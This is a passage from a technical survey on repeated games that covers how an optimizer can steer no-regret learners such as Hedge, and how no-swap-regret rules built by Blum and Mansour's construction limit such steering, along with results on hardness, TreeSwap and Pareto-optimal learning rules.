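Let $B$ be the average number of rounds between restarts. After each restart, the optimizer can play Top for $n$ rounds and then Bottom for just under $n$ rounds. If the learner still hasn't restarted, the optimizer alternates between Top and Bottom and earns about 0 per round until it does. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the optimizer earns 2 per round from round $1.1n$ to round $2n$ after the restart, provided the learner doesn't restart first. The chance of going $a$ rounds without a restart is about $e^{-a/B}$, so the average payoff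 per round approaches

$$2\left(e^{-1.1n/B}-e^{-2n/B}\right).$$

The optimizer earns the most, about 0.43, when $n$ is about $0.66B$. That is less than half of the 0.9 it could approach against a learner that never restarts, but still well above the Stackelberg value of 0.

The calculation leaves out the time Hedge takes to settle on Left, about 660 rounds at this step size, so it greatly overstates the optimizer's average for $B=1{,}000$. Frequent restarts can protect the learner from this plan. But as with regular restarts, the learner is no-regret only if $B$ grows with the length of the game. If the learner retunes its step size to $B$, the settling time shrinks as a share of each block as $B$ grows, and the optimizer's average rises toward 0.43.

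Some no-swap-regret learners keep a separate record for each action. When such a learner moves from Left to Right, as Hartline explains, it starts collecting payoffs on Right's record, where Mid looks better immediately because the optimizer is now playing Bottom. By contrast, a learner with random restarts has to wait for a restart to get a fresh record, and an optimizer can often finish a profitable cycle before that happens.

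*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that any learning rule with high swap regret, however it randomizes, lets an optimizer earn more than the Stackelberg value in some matrix game.

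## Whether hiding the rule or the payoffs protects it

So far the optimizer has known the learner's payoffs, the kind of rule it uses and the length of the game. A learner that hides this information instead of changing its rule may still be exploited, because its play reveals much of the information and some steering plans work without all of it.

### The horizon and the kind of rule

A secret horizon $T$ protects the learner only partly, because an optimizer can sometimes infer it from the learner's step size $\eta$. In each round, Hedge multiplies the ratio between two actions' probabilities by $\exp(\eta\times\text{payoff difference})$, so an optimizer that knows the payoffs can estimate $\eta$ from how fast the learner's play shifts. If it estimates $\eta\approx0.0105$ for a learner with $K=3$ actions, the formula $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$ gives a horizon of about 10,000 rounds.

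Hiding which mean-based rule it uses doesn't protect the learner, because one plan works against all of them. Hiding whether the rule is mean-based would help more, but in the three-action game the optimizer can test for this with little loss. It starts the two-phase plan and watches how the learner responds to the switch to Bottom. If the learner moves to Mid early, as the fast-adapting version of online gradient descent does, it isn't mean-based, and the optimizer can return to Top after seeing Mid 20 times. The optimizer loses about 270 units on this failed attempt against gradient descent with a step size of 0.0105, but earns a total of about 7,385 if the learner uses Hedge. The attempt is therefore worthwhile even if the optimizer thinks the chance of Hedge is only one in twenty.

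### Unknown payoffs

Hiding its payoffs can protect a learner better. Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't always secure even the Stackelberg value if it doesn't know the learner's payoffs and knows only that the learner is no-regret. In their example, the learner is one of two types, shown here with the example's small parameter set to 0.1.

| Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Type 1 learner earns | Type 2 learner earns |
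|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_1$ | $b_2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $b_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $b_2$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

A type 1 learner always prefers $b_2$, so the Stackelberg value is 0.1 and the optimizer reaches it by playing $a_2$. A type 2 learner prefers $b_1$ against $a_1$ and $b_2$ against $a_2$. Against this type, the optimizer does best by committing to an even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which makes $b_1$ a best response and earns the optimizer 0.5.

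But a type 2 learner can imitate type 1 by always playing $b_2$. An optimizer that does well against type 1 plays $a_2$ nearly all the time, and it does the same against the imitator because it sees the same behavior. The optimizer then earns about 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, while the learner earns about 1 instead of 0.5. The learner has almost no regret, since $b_2$ is its best response to $a_2$.

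Always playing $b_2$ isn't a no-regret rule, because the optimizer could play $a_1$ in every round. The learner in the proof therefore tracks how far the optimizer's earnings fall below 0.1 per round. If the shortfall passes a limit, the learner switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret rule. The limit is sublinear in $T$ but larger than the shortfall the optimizer's algorithm normally incurs against type 1, so the optimizer usually stops experimenting with $a_1$ before the learner switches.

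The learner has to know the optimizer's algorithm to set this limit. So the theorem shows that no single optimizer algorithm works against every no-regret learner, but it doesn't show that one learner can hide from every optimizer. If the optimizer knew a sublinear bound on the learner's regret, it could play $a_1$ for longer than a type 2 learner could ignore without exceeding that bound.

Hedge doesn't hide the learner's type. Suppose the optimizer plays $a_1$ for the first 300 of 10,000 rounds. With $\eta=0.0105$, a type 2 learner plays $b_1$ about 238 times on average and a type 1 learner about 138 times. The standard deviation is below 9 in both cases, so the optimizer can tell the two types apart with near certainty.

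### Reading payoffs from the learner's play

The optimizer needs to know only which of its own mixed strategies make each learner action a best response. These best responses stay the same if all the learner's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, or if a constant is added to all its payoffs against one of the optimizer's actions. Zhang and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate estimate of the learner's payoffs, up to these changes, is enough. If the estimation takes a sublinear number of rounds, the optimizer can commit to a slightly cautious strategy and lose only a sublinear amount compared with the Stackelberg value.

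They give two cases in which the optimizer can make such an estimate. Both assume that each player sees the other's probabilities.

In the simpler case, the learner has two actions and always shifts probability toward the one that was better against the optimizer's last mixed strategy. Suppose the shop chooses only between large and small orders. If the wholesaler charges the high price with probability 0.5, the shop shifts toward large orders, and at 0.75 it shifts toward small ones. The wholesaler can keep halving the interval that contains the boundary between these two responses, and after ten weeks it knows the boundary, 5/9, to within 0.001. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar search works if such a learner has more than two actions.

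The other case covers any number of actions but requires the optimizer to know the learner's regularizer and step size. If the shop uses Hedge, for example, a low-price week multiplies the ratio of its probability of a large order to its probability of a small one by $\exp(0.5\eta)$. The optimizer knows $\eta$, so it can take the logarithm and divide by $\eta$ to get 0.5, the difference between the two payoffs. One week at each price reveals every payoff difference that matters.

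A learner could try to hide its payoffs by adding random noise to them before updating. But the optimizer can repeat each action and average the noise out. By Zhang and colleagues' bound, if the optimizer explores for the right length of time, this averaging adds a loss for the optimizer of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Against a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$, their bound already allows a larger loss, of order $T^{3/4}$, without any noise.

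An optimizer that sees only the learner's actions needs more rounds, because it has to estimate the learner's probabilities from those actions. But if it learns the payoffs in a sublinear number of rounds, it can use any of the steering plans described earlier, because its exploration shifts the learner's totals by only a sublinear amount.

### Games that take exponentially long to learn

Some mean-based learners can make this search very slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* describes a game in which the optimizer has $M$ actions. For each action $a_j$, the learner has two responses, $b_j$ and $s_j$. One gives the learner a payoff of 1 against $a_j$ and the other gives 0, but the optimizer doesn't know which. The optimizer gets $j/M$ if it plays $a_j$ and the learner plays $b_j$, and 0 otherwise. It therefore has to find the highest $j$ for which $b_j$ is the learner's better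 response to $a_j$.

For each pair of optimizer actions, the learner also has a safety action that earns a payoff of 2/3 against either one. Suppose the optimizer has played $a_1$ for 1,000 rounds and now plays $a_2$ for $n$ rounds. The right response to $a_2$ has a total payoff of $n$, while the safety action for the pair has $\tfrac23(1{,}000+n)$. The right response overtakes it only after $n=2{,}000$. Testing $a_3$ then takes about 4,000 rounds, and testing the twentieth action takes more than 500 million. The proof allows some slack and uses a growth factor of 3/2 instead of 2, which still makes the number of rounds exponential in $M$.

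This bound applies to one particular mean-based learner, which rounds small probabilities down to zero and so never plays an action that trails by more than a small margin. Ordinary Hedge keeps every probability positive, so an optimizer that could see the probabilities and knew the step size would need only one round per action.

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer can find its best commitment in this game in a number of rounds polynomial in $M$. While the optimizer plays $a_2$, each round in which the learner uses a safety action adds at least 1/3 to the learner's regret for not having played the right response. Earlier rounds may have offset some of this regret, but the paper shows that the offset is limited. The optimizer can therefore play each action until one of that action's two possible responses has appeared often enough.

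So in this game the learner that is safe from steering reveals its best responses much sooner. This doesn't hurt the learner, because the Stackelberg outcome earns it 1, its highest payoff in the game, while a safety action earns it at most 2/3. Both players do worse if the optimizer takes a long time to find that outcome.

The same paper shows that forgetting old payoffs also speeds up the search. If the learner has low regret over every sufficiently long window of rounds, as with some versions of online gradient descent, the optimizer can test a mixed strategy without first having to outweigh all the earlier rounds. This lets it find a nearly optimal commitment in polynomial time, provided no action is a best response to only a tiny range of mixed strategies. A learning rule that reacts quickly can therefore make the learner's payoffs easier to discover, even though it can also spoil a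 long build-up by the optimizer.

### Simulators and unreliable advice

An optimizer with a copy of the learner can avoid the exponential search. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a simulator as a program that takes any history of play and predicts the learner's next mixed strategy. With a simulator, the optimizer can start each test from an empty history, so later tests don't have to outweigh earlier ones. In the game with safety actions, testing the twentieth action takes no longer than testing the first.

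Handina and colleagues assume that the simulator has low regret after a short initial period, and that the commitment it suggests has a value within $\delta$ of the best possible. They also exclude games in which some action is a best response to only a tiny range of mixed strategies. Under these assumptions, the optimizer can get within $\delta+\varepsilon$ of the Stackelberg value per round. The total number of interactions with the simulator and the learner is polynomial in the numbers of actions and $1/\varepsilon$.

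Secrecy therefore fails if the optimizer can obtain or reproduce both the learner's program and its payoffs. A copy of the shop's ordering software would be much less useful to the wholesaler if it contained another shop's costs.

An optimizer can do badly if it mispredicts the learner's payoffs. In one of Handina and colleagues' examples, the optimizer does best by committing to play its first action with probability 2/3, which earns it 1/3 per round. If its prediction is slightly wrong in one direction, it chooses 0.7 instead and earns 0.3. If the prediction is wrong by the same amount in the other direction, the learner responds differently to the probability it chooses, and the optimizer loses about 3.7 per round.

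The optimizer can check the prediction here by testing probabilities slightly above and below 0.7. If the learner's best response changes between them, the true boundary lies in that range. In some larger games, confirming a prediction against a learner with low regret over windows of $\phi$ rounds takes on the order of $\phi$ times the product of the two players' numbers of actions, measured in rounds. With ten actions each and windows of 100 rounds, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds. Handina and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee, against every no-regret learner, both a payoff close to the Stackelberg value whenever the prediction is good and low regret for the optimizer whenever it is bad.

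Their setting allows advice with no guarantee. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) instead studies play against an opponent drawn from a probability distribution.

### The difficulty of computing a plan

An optimizer that knows the learning rule and the payoffs still has to compute a good plan, and Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that this is hard against Hedge. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence of actions whose average payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best sequence's.

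Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this to every mean-based rule whose threshold $\gamma T$ grows more slowly than $T^{1-\zeta}$, for some fixed $\zeta$ between 0 and 1/2. Hedge with a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$ meets this condition. Their result holds for each rule separately, so tailoring the planning algorithm to one known rule doesn't help. Letting the optimizer use mixed strategies doesn't help either, even if its plan only has to compete with the best sequence of single actions.

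The proof turns a problem about independent sets in graphs into a game. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Dinur and Safra showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a large independent set from graphs in which the largest one is at least 128 times smaller.

The optimizer has a setup action and two actions for each vertex, one to activate it and one to harvest it. The learner has a rewarding action for each vertex, an alarm for each vertex and each edge, and a neutral action whose payoff is always 0. The optimizer earns 1 only if it harvests a vertex while the learner plays that vertex's rewarding action. With ten vertices, the learner's totals could change as follows when the optimizer processes vertex $v$.

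| After | Rewarding action for $v$ | Alarm for $v$ | Alarm for an edge from $v$ to an unused vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 setup rounds | −100 | −150 | −150 |
| 150 activations of $v$ | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 harvests of $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

During the harvest, the rewarding action has the highest total, so a learner that follows the leader plays it and the optimizer earns 50. The optimizer can repeat this with another vertex, but not with a neighbor of $v$. Activating a neighbor would bring the total for their shared edge's alarm action to 150, above the total of 50 for the neighbor's rewarding action. The learner would play the alarm action, and the optimizer would earn nothing. A large independent set therefore gives a profitable plan.

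Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis must also show that every profitable plan reveals a large independent set, even if it mixes actions in each round. They look at stretches of the game in which the number of setup rounds grows by less than half. Within a stretch, they select the vertices that the optimizer activated often and whose neighbors it rarely activated. Two selected vertices can't share an edge, and the size of the largest set found this way limits how much the plan could earn. A fast algorithm for nearly optimal plans would therefore solve the graph problem.

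### Easy gains in hard games

This result gives a learner little protection, because the optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value without finding a nearly optimal plan. We can see this in the hard games themselves. With $N$ vertices, solving the linear programs gives a Stackelberg value of $1/(2N+4)$. A plan that processes $n$ vertices from an independent set, and stops there, earns an average of

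$$\frac{n}{2N+4n}$$

per round against a learner that follows the leader, and approaches this against any mean-based learner in a long enough game.

With ten vertices, the Stackelberg value is about 0.042. Two vertices without a shared edge give the optimizer 0.071, and it can find such a pair, if one exists, by checking at most 45 pairs. An independent set of five would give it 0.125. Finding the largest independent set is hard, but the learner already loses to a plan that uses only two vertices. In the three-action game, the optimizer can find the best plan without a search.

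The hard games are also very long relative to their size. With $\zeta=0.4$, the construction turns a graph with $N$ vertices into a game of $6N^5$ rounds. A graph with ten vertices gives 600,000 rounds, although a computer can check all 1,024 sets of its vertices immediately. A graph with 100 vertices gives 60 billion rounds. Shorter games may also be hard, but this proof doesn't show it.

The construction also depends on exact payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much the payoffs can vary randomly before the result fails, and whether larger variation would make nearly optimal plans easy to compute.

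## Choosing a no-swap-regret rule

A mean-based learner remains open to steering even if it adds noise, keeps its rule secret or relies on hard computations. It can protect itself by keeping a separate record of payoffs for each action, which Blum and Mansour showed can turn any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule. The optimizer can then earn at most the Stackelberg value plus an amount proportional to the learner's swap regret.

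### One record for each action

A learner with $K$ actions runs $K$ copies of a no-regret rule such as Hedge, one for each action. Every copy has its own totals and gives its own probabilities. Write $q_t(a,b)$ for the probability that the copy for action $a$ gives to action $b$ in round $t$. In each round the learner

1. computes all the $q_t(a,b)$ from the copies' totals,
2. finds probabilities $x_t$ that satisfy $x_t(b)=\sum_a x_t(a)\,q_t(a,b)$ for every $b$,
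3. draws its action from $x_t$,
4. observes the payoff $u_t(b)$ of every action and adds $x_t(a)\,u_t(b)$ to the total for $b$ in the copy for $a$.

Step 2 finds $x_t$, the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, by solving one system of $K$ linear equations. If the learner draws an action $a$ from $x_t$ and then draws its actual move from the copy for $a$, the move also has distribution $x_t$. The learner therefore uses the copy for $a$ with the same probability that it plays $a$, and step 4 assigns that copy the same share of the round.

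Hartline gives the short proof that this works. If the copy for $a$ has regret of at most $R_a$ on the payoffs it received, then for any substitute $\pi(a)$

$$\sum_t x_t(a)\,u_t(\pi(a))-\sum_t x_t(a)\sum_b q_t(a,b)\,u_t(b)\;\le\;R_a .$$

We sum these inequalities over all $a$. By step 2, the subtracted terms add up to the learner's own expected payoff. The left side is therefore the gain from the substitution rule $\pi$, so swap regret is at most $\sum_a R_a$.

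Adding up $K$ copies of the usual Hedge bound would give $K\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$. But the copies share a single unit of probability in each round, so most of them receive much smaller payoffs than a learner on its own would. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and the same step size $\eta$ for every copy, the combined bound is

$$\frac{K\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

which is $\sqrt{(T/2)\,K\ln K}$ for $\eta=\sqrt{8K\ln K/T}$. This is $\sqrt K$ times the bound for external regret.

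### The two-phase plan fails

In the three-action game, the optimizer earned about 7,385 from Hedge by playing Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. Suppose the learner instead runs three copies of Hedge with the same step size, $\eta=0.0105$. After the 5,000 Top rounds, the copies give roughly these probabilities.

| Copy for | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 98.3% | 0% | 1.7% |
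| Mid | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Right | 75% | 0% | 25% |

The stationary distribution puts about 98% on Left and 2% on Right. So far the learner looks much like an ordinary Hedge learner, but under Hedge, Mid was 5,000 units behind Right at this point. Here the learner has played Right in only about 1,030 of the Top rounds, so on Right's record Mid is about 1,030 units behind.

When the optimizer changes to Bottom, the learner stays on Left for about 500 rounds and then moves to Right, as Hedge does. Each round the learner plays Right, Mid gains one unit on Right in Right's record. After about 1,100 of these rounds, the learner moves to Mid. By round 7,000 it plays Mid about 90% of the time, while Hedge plays Right more than 99% of the time.

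| Optimizer's move | Expected rounds on Left | On Mid | On Right | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, 5,000 rounds | 3,875 | 95 | 1,030 | −2,250 |
| Bottom, 5,000 rounds | 540 | 3,310 | 1,150 | −4,320 |
| Total | 4,415 | 3,405 | 2,180 | −6,570 |

The optimizer loses about 0.66 per round. The learner earns about 3,060 instead of losing 40, and its swap regret is about 270 instead of 3,795.

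Against Hedge, the Top rounds in which the learner played Left kept Mid behind later. Under a no-swap-regret rule, those rounds go on Left's record and don't affect the learner's play after it moves to Right. Only Top rounds in which the learner played Right can keep it there later, and the optimizer lost 2 units in each of them. The optimizer can win back that amount during the Bottom phase, but very little more.

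If every copy followed the leader on its own record, the learner would never play Right against Top. It would then leave Right almost immediately after arriving there, as Hartline describes. Copies of Hedge take longer to leave because they sometimes play Right early in the game.

This learner draws its actions at random, as Hedge does. Unlike a learner that restarts or discounts, it keeps all its past payoffs and sorts them by action.

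### A limit on what any plan can earn

Even if one of the optimizer's plans fails, another may still work, but low swap regret keeps the optimizer close to the Stackelberg value $V$ whatever its plan. How close depends on the game. The proof by Deng and colleagues divides by the smallest payoff gap between a badly chosen action and the best response. That gap depends on how the game went, so the proof doesn't show how quickly the optimizer's advantage disappears. Hartline's version replaces the gap with a constant $C$ that depends only on the payoffs.

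For each learner action $b$ and each $r\ge0$, let $V_b(r)$ be the most the optimizer can earn per round from $b$ with a mixed strategy to which $b$ is within $r$ of a best response. At $r=0$ this is the linear program from the calculation of the Stackelberg value, so $V_b(0)\le V$. Raising $r$ only loosens the constraints, and the solution of such a program is a concave function made of straight pieces. Some constant $C$ therefore satisfies

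$$V_b(r)\le V+Cr\quad\text{for every } b \text{ and } r.$$

(If $b$ is never a best response, the program has no solution until $r$ reaches some positive value, and a large enough $C$ still works.)

Now take any $T$ rounds of play. Let $n_b$ be the expected number of rounds in which the learner played $b$, and let $\alpha^b$ be the optimizer's average mixed strategy in those rounds. Let $\rho_b$ be how much more per round the best substitute for $b$ would have earned. Then $b$ is within $\rho_b$ of a best response to $\alpha^b$, and the learner's swap regret is $R=\sum_b n_b\rho_b$. The optimizer's expected total is

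$$\sum_b n_b\,u_O(\alpha^b,b)\;\le\;\sum_b n_b V_b(\rho_b)\;\le\;\sum_b n_b\,(V+C\rho_b)\;=\;VT+CR .$$

This argument doesn't depend on the order of the optimizer's moves. It also holds for an optimizer that reacts to the learner's draws, as long as the bound on $R$ holds for every sequence of moves.

In the three-action game, Right is within $r$ of a best response if the optimizer plays Top with probability at least $(1-r)/2$. The optimizer can then earn at most $2r$ from Right, and it never earns a positive amount from Left or Mid, so $C=2$. Hedge had swap regret of 3,795, so the optimizer could earn at most 7,590, and the two-phase plan earned 7,385. Accounting for this game's wider range of payoffs, the three copies of Hedge can't have swap regret above about 366 over 10,000 rounds, so no plan can earn more than about 730 from them, or 0.07 per round.

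In the game between the shop and the wholesaler, $C$ is 2/3. The shop's external regret already limited the wholesaler's gain by the same factor, so a no-swap-regret rule would help the shop little against this wholesaler.

### Games with a large constant

Under the guarantee, the optimizer's advantage disappears in the long run, but a large $C$ can make this very slow. Hartline gives an example with two actions for each player. The learner's payoff comes first.

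| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 1 | 0.01, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The optimizer earns something only if it plays Up and the learner plays Left. If the optimizer plays Up with any positive probability, the learner strictly prefers Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But the learner gives up only 0.01 by playing Left against Up. With swap regret of 0.005 per round, the learner could play Left against Up in half the rounds, and the optimizer would earn 0.5 per round. In this game $C$ is 100. If $\varepsilon$ replaces the payoff of 0.01, $C$ is $1/\varepsilon$, so $C$ is unbounded across games.

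An ordinary learner concedes nearly this much. Suppose it runs Hedge over 10,000 rounds with the step size for two actions, $\eta\approx0.0083$, and the optimizer always plays Up. With only two actions, Hedge is also a no-swap-regret rule. The two actions' totals move apart by only 0.01 per round, so the learner still plays Left about 3,990 times and the optimizer earns 0.4 per round. Over a million rounds with the step size retuned, the optimizer's average falls to 0.08.

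The learner loses only 40 units in the 10,000 rounds, so someone who cares only about the learner's payoff may not mind. If the optimizer's gain is itself a problem, for example because the two are competitors, the sensible precaution is to calculate $C$ for the games the learner is likely to play and multiply it by the swap-regret bound for the planned number of rounds.

### Every other kind of rule is exploitable somewhere

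An optimizer can exploit any rule with high swap regret in some matrix game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* shows that if a rule has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, then in some matrix game an optimizer can earn $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds.

The construction pays the optimizer for the learner's mistakes. Take the sequence of payoffs on which the rule does badly and the substitution rule $\pi$ that would have gained the learner $R$. Give the optimizer one action for each payoff vector in the sequence, and set

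$$u_O(a,b)=\tfrac12\big[u_L(a,\pi(b))-u_L(a,b)\big].$$

The optimizer reproduces the bad sequence by playing these actions in order, and the learner responds as it did before. The optimizer collects half the gain from each substitution, for a total of $R/2$. If it instead committed to a mixed strategy, the learner would best-respond and no substitution could improve on that response, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0.

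For Hedge, we can use the payoffs from the two-phase plan and a substitution rule that replaces Right with Mid and leaves the other actions unchanged. This gives the following game.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, −0.5 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

This is the three-action game with the optimizer's payoffs for Right cut to a quarter and the penalty for Mid removed. The two-phase plan earns about 1,900 here, half of Hedge's swap regret of 3,795.

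A longer bad sequence could contain a different payoff vector in every round, and the optimizer would then need $T$ actions. The paper avoids this by giving the optimizer one action for each way of assigning the learner's $N$ actions a payoff of 1 or −1. Mixtures of these $2^N$ actions can produce any payoff vector with entries between −1 and 1.

This also gives a single game that works for infinitely many horizons. If a learning rule's swap regret isn't sublinear, it is at least some fixed fraction of $T$ for infinitely many values of $T$. The constructed game depends only on the substitution rule $\pi$, and there are only $N^N$ such rules, so one of them must recur for infinitely many of those horizons. In the game for that $\pi$, the optimizer's gain exceeds the Stackelberg value by an amount linear in $T$ at each of these horizons.

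Low swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient for safety in every matrix game, but a designer who knows which games a learner will face may not need it. With ten learner actions, the constructed game has 1,024 optimizer actions, and the optimizer's payoffs exactly match the learner's regret. Few real opponents have such incentives. The paper notes that $2N$ optimizer actions, or 20 here, are enough if the rule also does badly on payoffs between $-1/N$ and $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of learner actions. Hedge meets this condition in long games, since smaller payoffs only slow it down.

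An opponent doesn't always profit from a learner's high swap regret, as the shop's game showed. Swap regret matters most when the learner doesn't know its opponent's payoffs and so can't check whether the opponent profits from the learner's mistakes.

### How many rounds it takes

The main drawback of the construction is that it learns more slowly. The table shows how many rounds it takes for the bounds above to guarantee regret of at most 0.01 per round, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

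| Actions | External regret, one copy of Hedge | Swap regret, one copy per action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 16,500 |
| 10 | 11,500 | 115,000 |
| 100 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 35 million |

Swap regret always requires $K$ times as many rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, but the difference can also appear in easy conditions. During the 5,000 Top rounds, when Left was always the best action, Hedge earned about 395 and the three copies earned about 290.

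The learner also has to store $K^2$ totals and solve a linear system every round. With 100 actions, that means 10,000 totals, which a computer can handle easily. The storage and computation become an obstacle in a game such as poker, where a strategy specifies a move for every possible situation, so the number of strategies is exponential in the size of the game.

Blum and Mansour asked whether the large gap between external and swap regret was necessary. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) answered in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* with a construction called TreeSwap. If a rule reaches external regret of $\varepsilon$ per round after $M$ rounds, TreeSwap turns it into a rule with swap regret of at most $\varepsilon+1/d$ per round after $M^d$ rounds, for any whole number $d$. The number of actions $K$ affects this bound only through $M$, which grows with $\ln K$ for Hedge. Peng and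 Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, also gave an algorithm that reaches any constant swap regret per round in a number of rounds polynomial in $\log K$.

For a fixed target this is an exponential improvement in $K$, but the exponent $d$ must exceed one over the target. Suppose the target is 0.5 per round, half the full range of payoffs. With the Hedge bound for $M$ and the best choice of $d$, TreeSwap needs fewer rounds than Blum and Mansour's construction only if the learner has more than about 500,000 actions. For a target of 0.2, the learner would need more than $10^{23}$ actions. A learner with a few dozen actions should therefore use Blum and Mansour's construction, which runs one copy per action.

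TreeSwap is more useful when the set of actions is very large or infinite but has a good no-regret rule. Dagan and colleagues use it to compute approximate correlated equilibria of games with many successive moves. For any constant accuracy, this takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. TreeSwap is also faster. With $K$ actions, it takes time proportional to $K$ per round on average, whereas the older constructions need at least order $K^3$ in total.

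Their lower bound shows that no rule can be much faster. To guarantee swap regret of at most $\varepsilon$ per round, any rule needs either about $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, or a number of rounds exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. This holds even if the adversary draws all the payoffs before the first round from a distribution that doesn't depend on the learner's rule.

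These faster rates apply to swap regret calculated from the learner's probabilities. If we calculate it from the actions the learner drew, about $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are necessary for every $\varepsilon$. More rounds are needed because a learner that spreads 1,000 draws over a million actions will play almost every chosen action only once, so a substitution rule can replace each one with whatever happened to be best in that round. The limit of $VT+CR$ on the optimizer's expected earnings depends only on the regret calculated from probabilities, so the faster rates are enough to protect against steering.

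Under bandit feedback, the learner can combine one copy per action with payoff estimates like those in EXP3. The best earlier methods needed about $K^2\ln K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Dagan and colleagues reduce this to $K$ times a power of $\ln K$ for any constant $\varepsilon$, where the exponent again grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. How much slower this is than full feedback depends on how we calculate regret. If we use the actions drawn, full feedback also needs about $K$ rounds for constant $\varepsilon$, so the two differ only by a power of $\ln K$. If we use the learner's probabilities, full feedback needs only a power of $\ln K$ rounds, so bandit feedback takes $K$ times as long, up to logarithmic factors.

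### What the learner itself earns

A rule that limits the optimizer's payoff may still earn the learner little. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider compare rules by the learner's payoff in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024). In their setting, the learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's, and chooses a rule in advance. The optimizer then plays its best plan against that rule. One rule dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible optimizer, up to a sublinear amount, and a linear amount more against some optimizer. A rule that no other rule dominates is Pareto-optimal.

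Every no-swap-regret rule is provably Pareto-optimal, while Hedge and other follow-the-regularized-leader rules are dominated in some games. In those games, a learner using Hedge could switch to another rule and do better against some opponents without doing worse against any.

They also show that all no-swap-regret rules are equivalent in the long run, because each rule offers the optimizer the same set of possible outcomes. Against any of them, the optimizer can do no better than commit to a fixed strategy and let the learner best respond. The choice between these rules therefore depends on their speed and how much computation they need.

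A Pareto-optimal rule can still earn less than another rule against a particular opponent. Suppose the shop places a large order every week until the wholesaler first charges the high price, and always buys from the rival after that. A wholesaler that knows this does best to charge the low price until the end, so the shop earns about 1 per week. With a no-swap-regret rule, the shop would earn only about 0.44, because the wholesaler would commit to charging the high price with probability 5/9. But the threat works only if the wholesaler wants the shop's orders. A wholesaler that didn't care about them might charge the high price once and the low price ever after, and the shop would go on earning 0 per week when it could have earned 1.

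### Why an opponent may not want such a rule

A player that faces a no-swap-regret learner can often earn more by not using a no-swap-regret rule itself. For example, if the wholesaler and the shop both have low swap regret, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The wholesaler earns nothing in any of them, for the same reason that it earns nothing in a Nash equilibrium. By committing to a fixed mixture of prices instead, it can earn close to 0.733 a week.

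*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* works out when a pair of no-swap-regret rules is stable, if both players choose their rules before the game begins. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the other player can secure its Stackelberg value but not a linear amount more. So the pair is stable only if each player already earns the Stackelberg value it would get by being the one who commits. Some pair of no-swap-regret rules achieves this exactly when the game has a correlated equilibrium that gives both players these values. Every pair does so only if all correlated equilibria give them. A linear program can check both conditions quickly.

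Most games without a pure Nash equilibrium fail even the weaker condition. A correlated equilibrium can give a player its Stackelberg value only if it consists entirely of that player's Stackelberg outcomes. After even tiny random changes to the payoffs, each player almost certainly has just one such outcome, in which the other player responds with a single action. Both players can therefore get their Stackelberg values only if the two outcomes are the same. Each player then plays a single action that is a best response to the other's, so the pair of actions is a pure Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games are an important exception, since both players' Stackelberg values equal what they earn in equilibrium.

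The loss from staying with a no-swap-regret rule can be large. In one game found by a random search, with four actions per player, a player earns 0 per round if both players have low swap regret and 4/3 if it commits.

A player has to know or learn the other's payoffs to find the best commitment. In some games, though, a player can gain just by switching to a rule with a weaker guarantee. In the following game, from the same paper, the column player has low swap regret throughout, and its payoff is listed first.

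| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| $a_3$ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |

The row player earns 0 per round if it also has low swap regret, but if it has only low external regret, it earns at least 0 and may earn as much as 1. For example, the column player could play $b_2$ in half the rounds, while the row player plays $a_2$ two thirds of the time and $a_3$ one third. In the other half, the column player plays $b_3$ while the row player plays $a_1$ two thirds of the time and $a_3$ one third. The column player has no swap regret, because no other action would have earned it more in the rounds where it plays $b_2$ or in those where it plays $b_3$. The row player averages 1, and no single action would have earned it more.

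The row player would, however, have gained by replacing $a_2$ with $a_3$, so a row player with low swap regret would stop playing $a_2$ in those rounds. The column player would have no more reason to play $b_2$, and the arrangement would break down. A row player that knew the column player's payoffs could earn about 5/3 per round by committing to play $a_1$ two thirds of the time and $a_3$ one third.

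## Adjusting for private information in auctions and contracts

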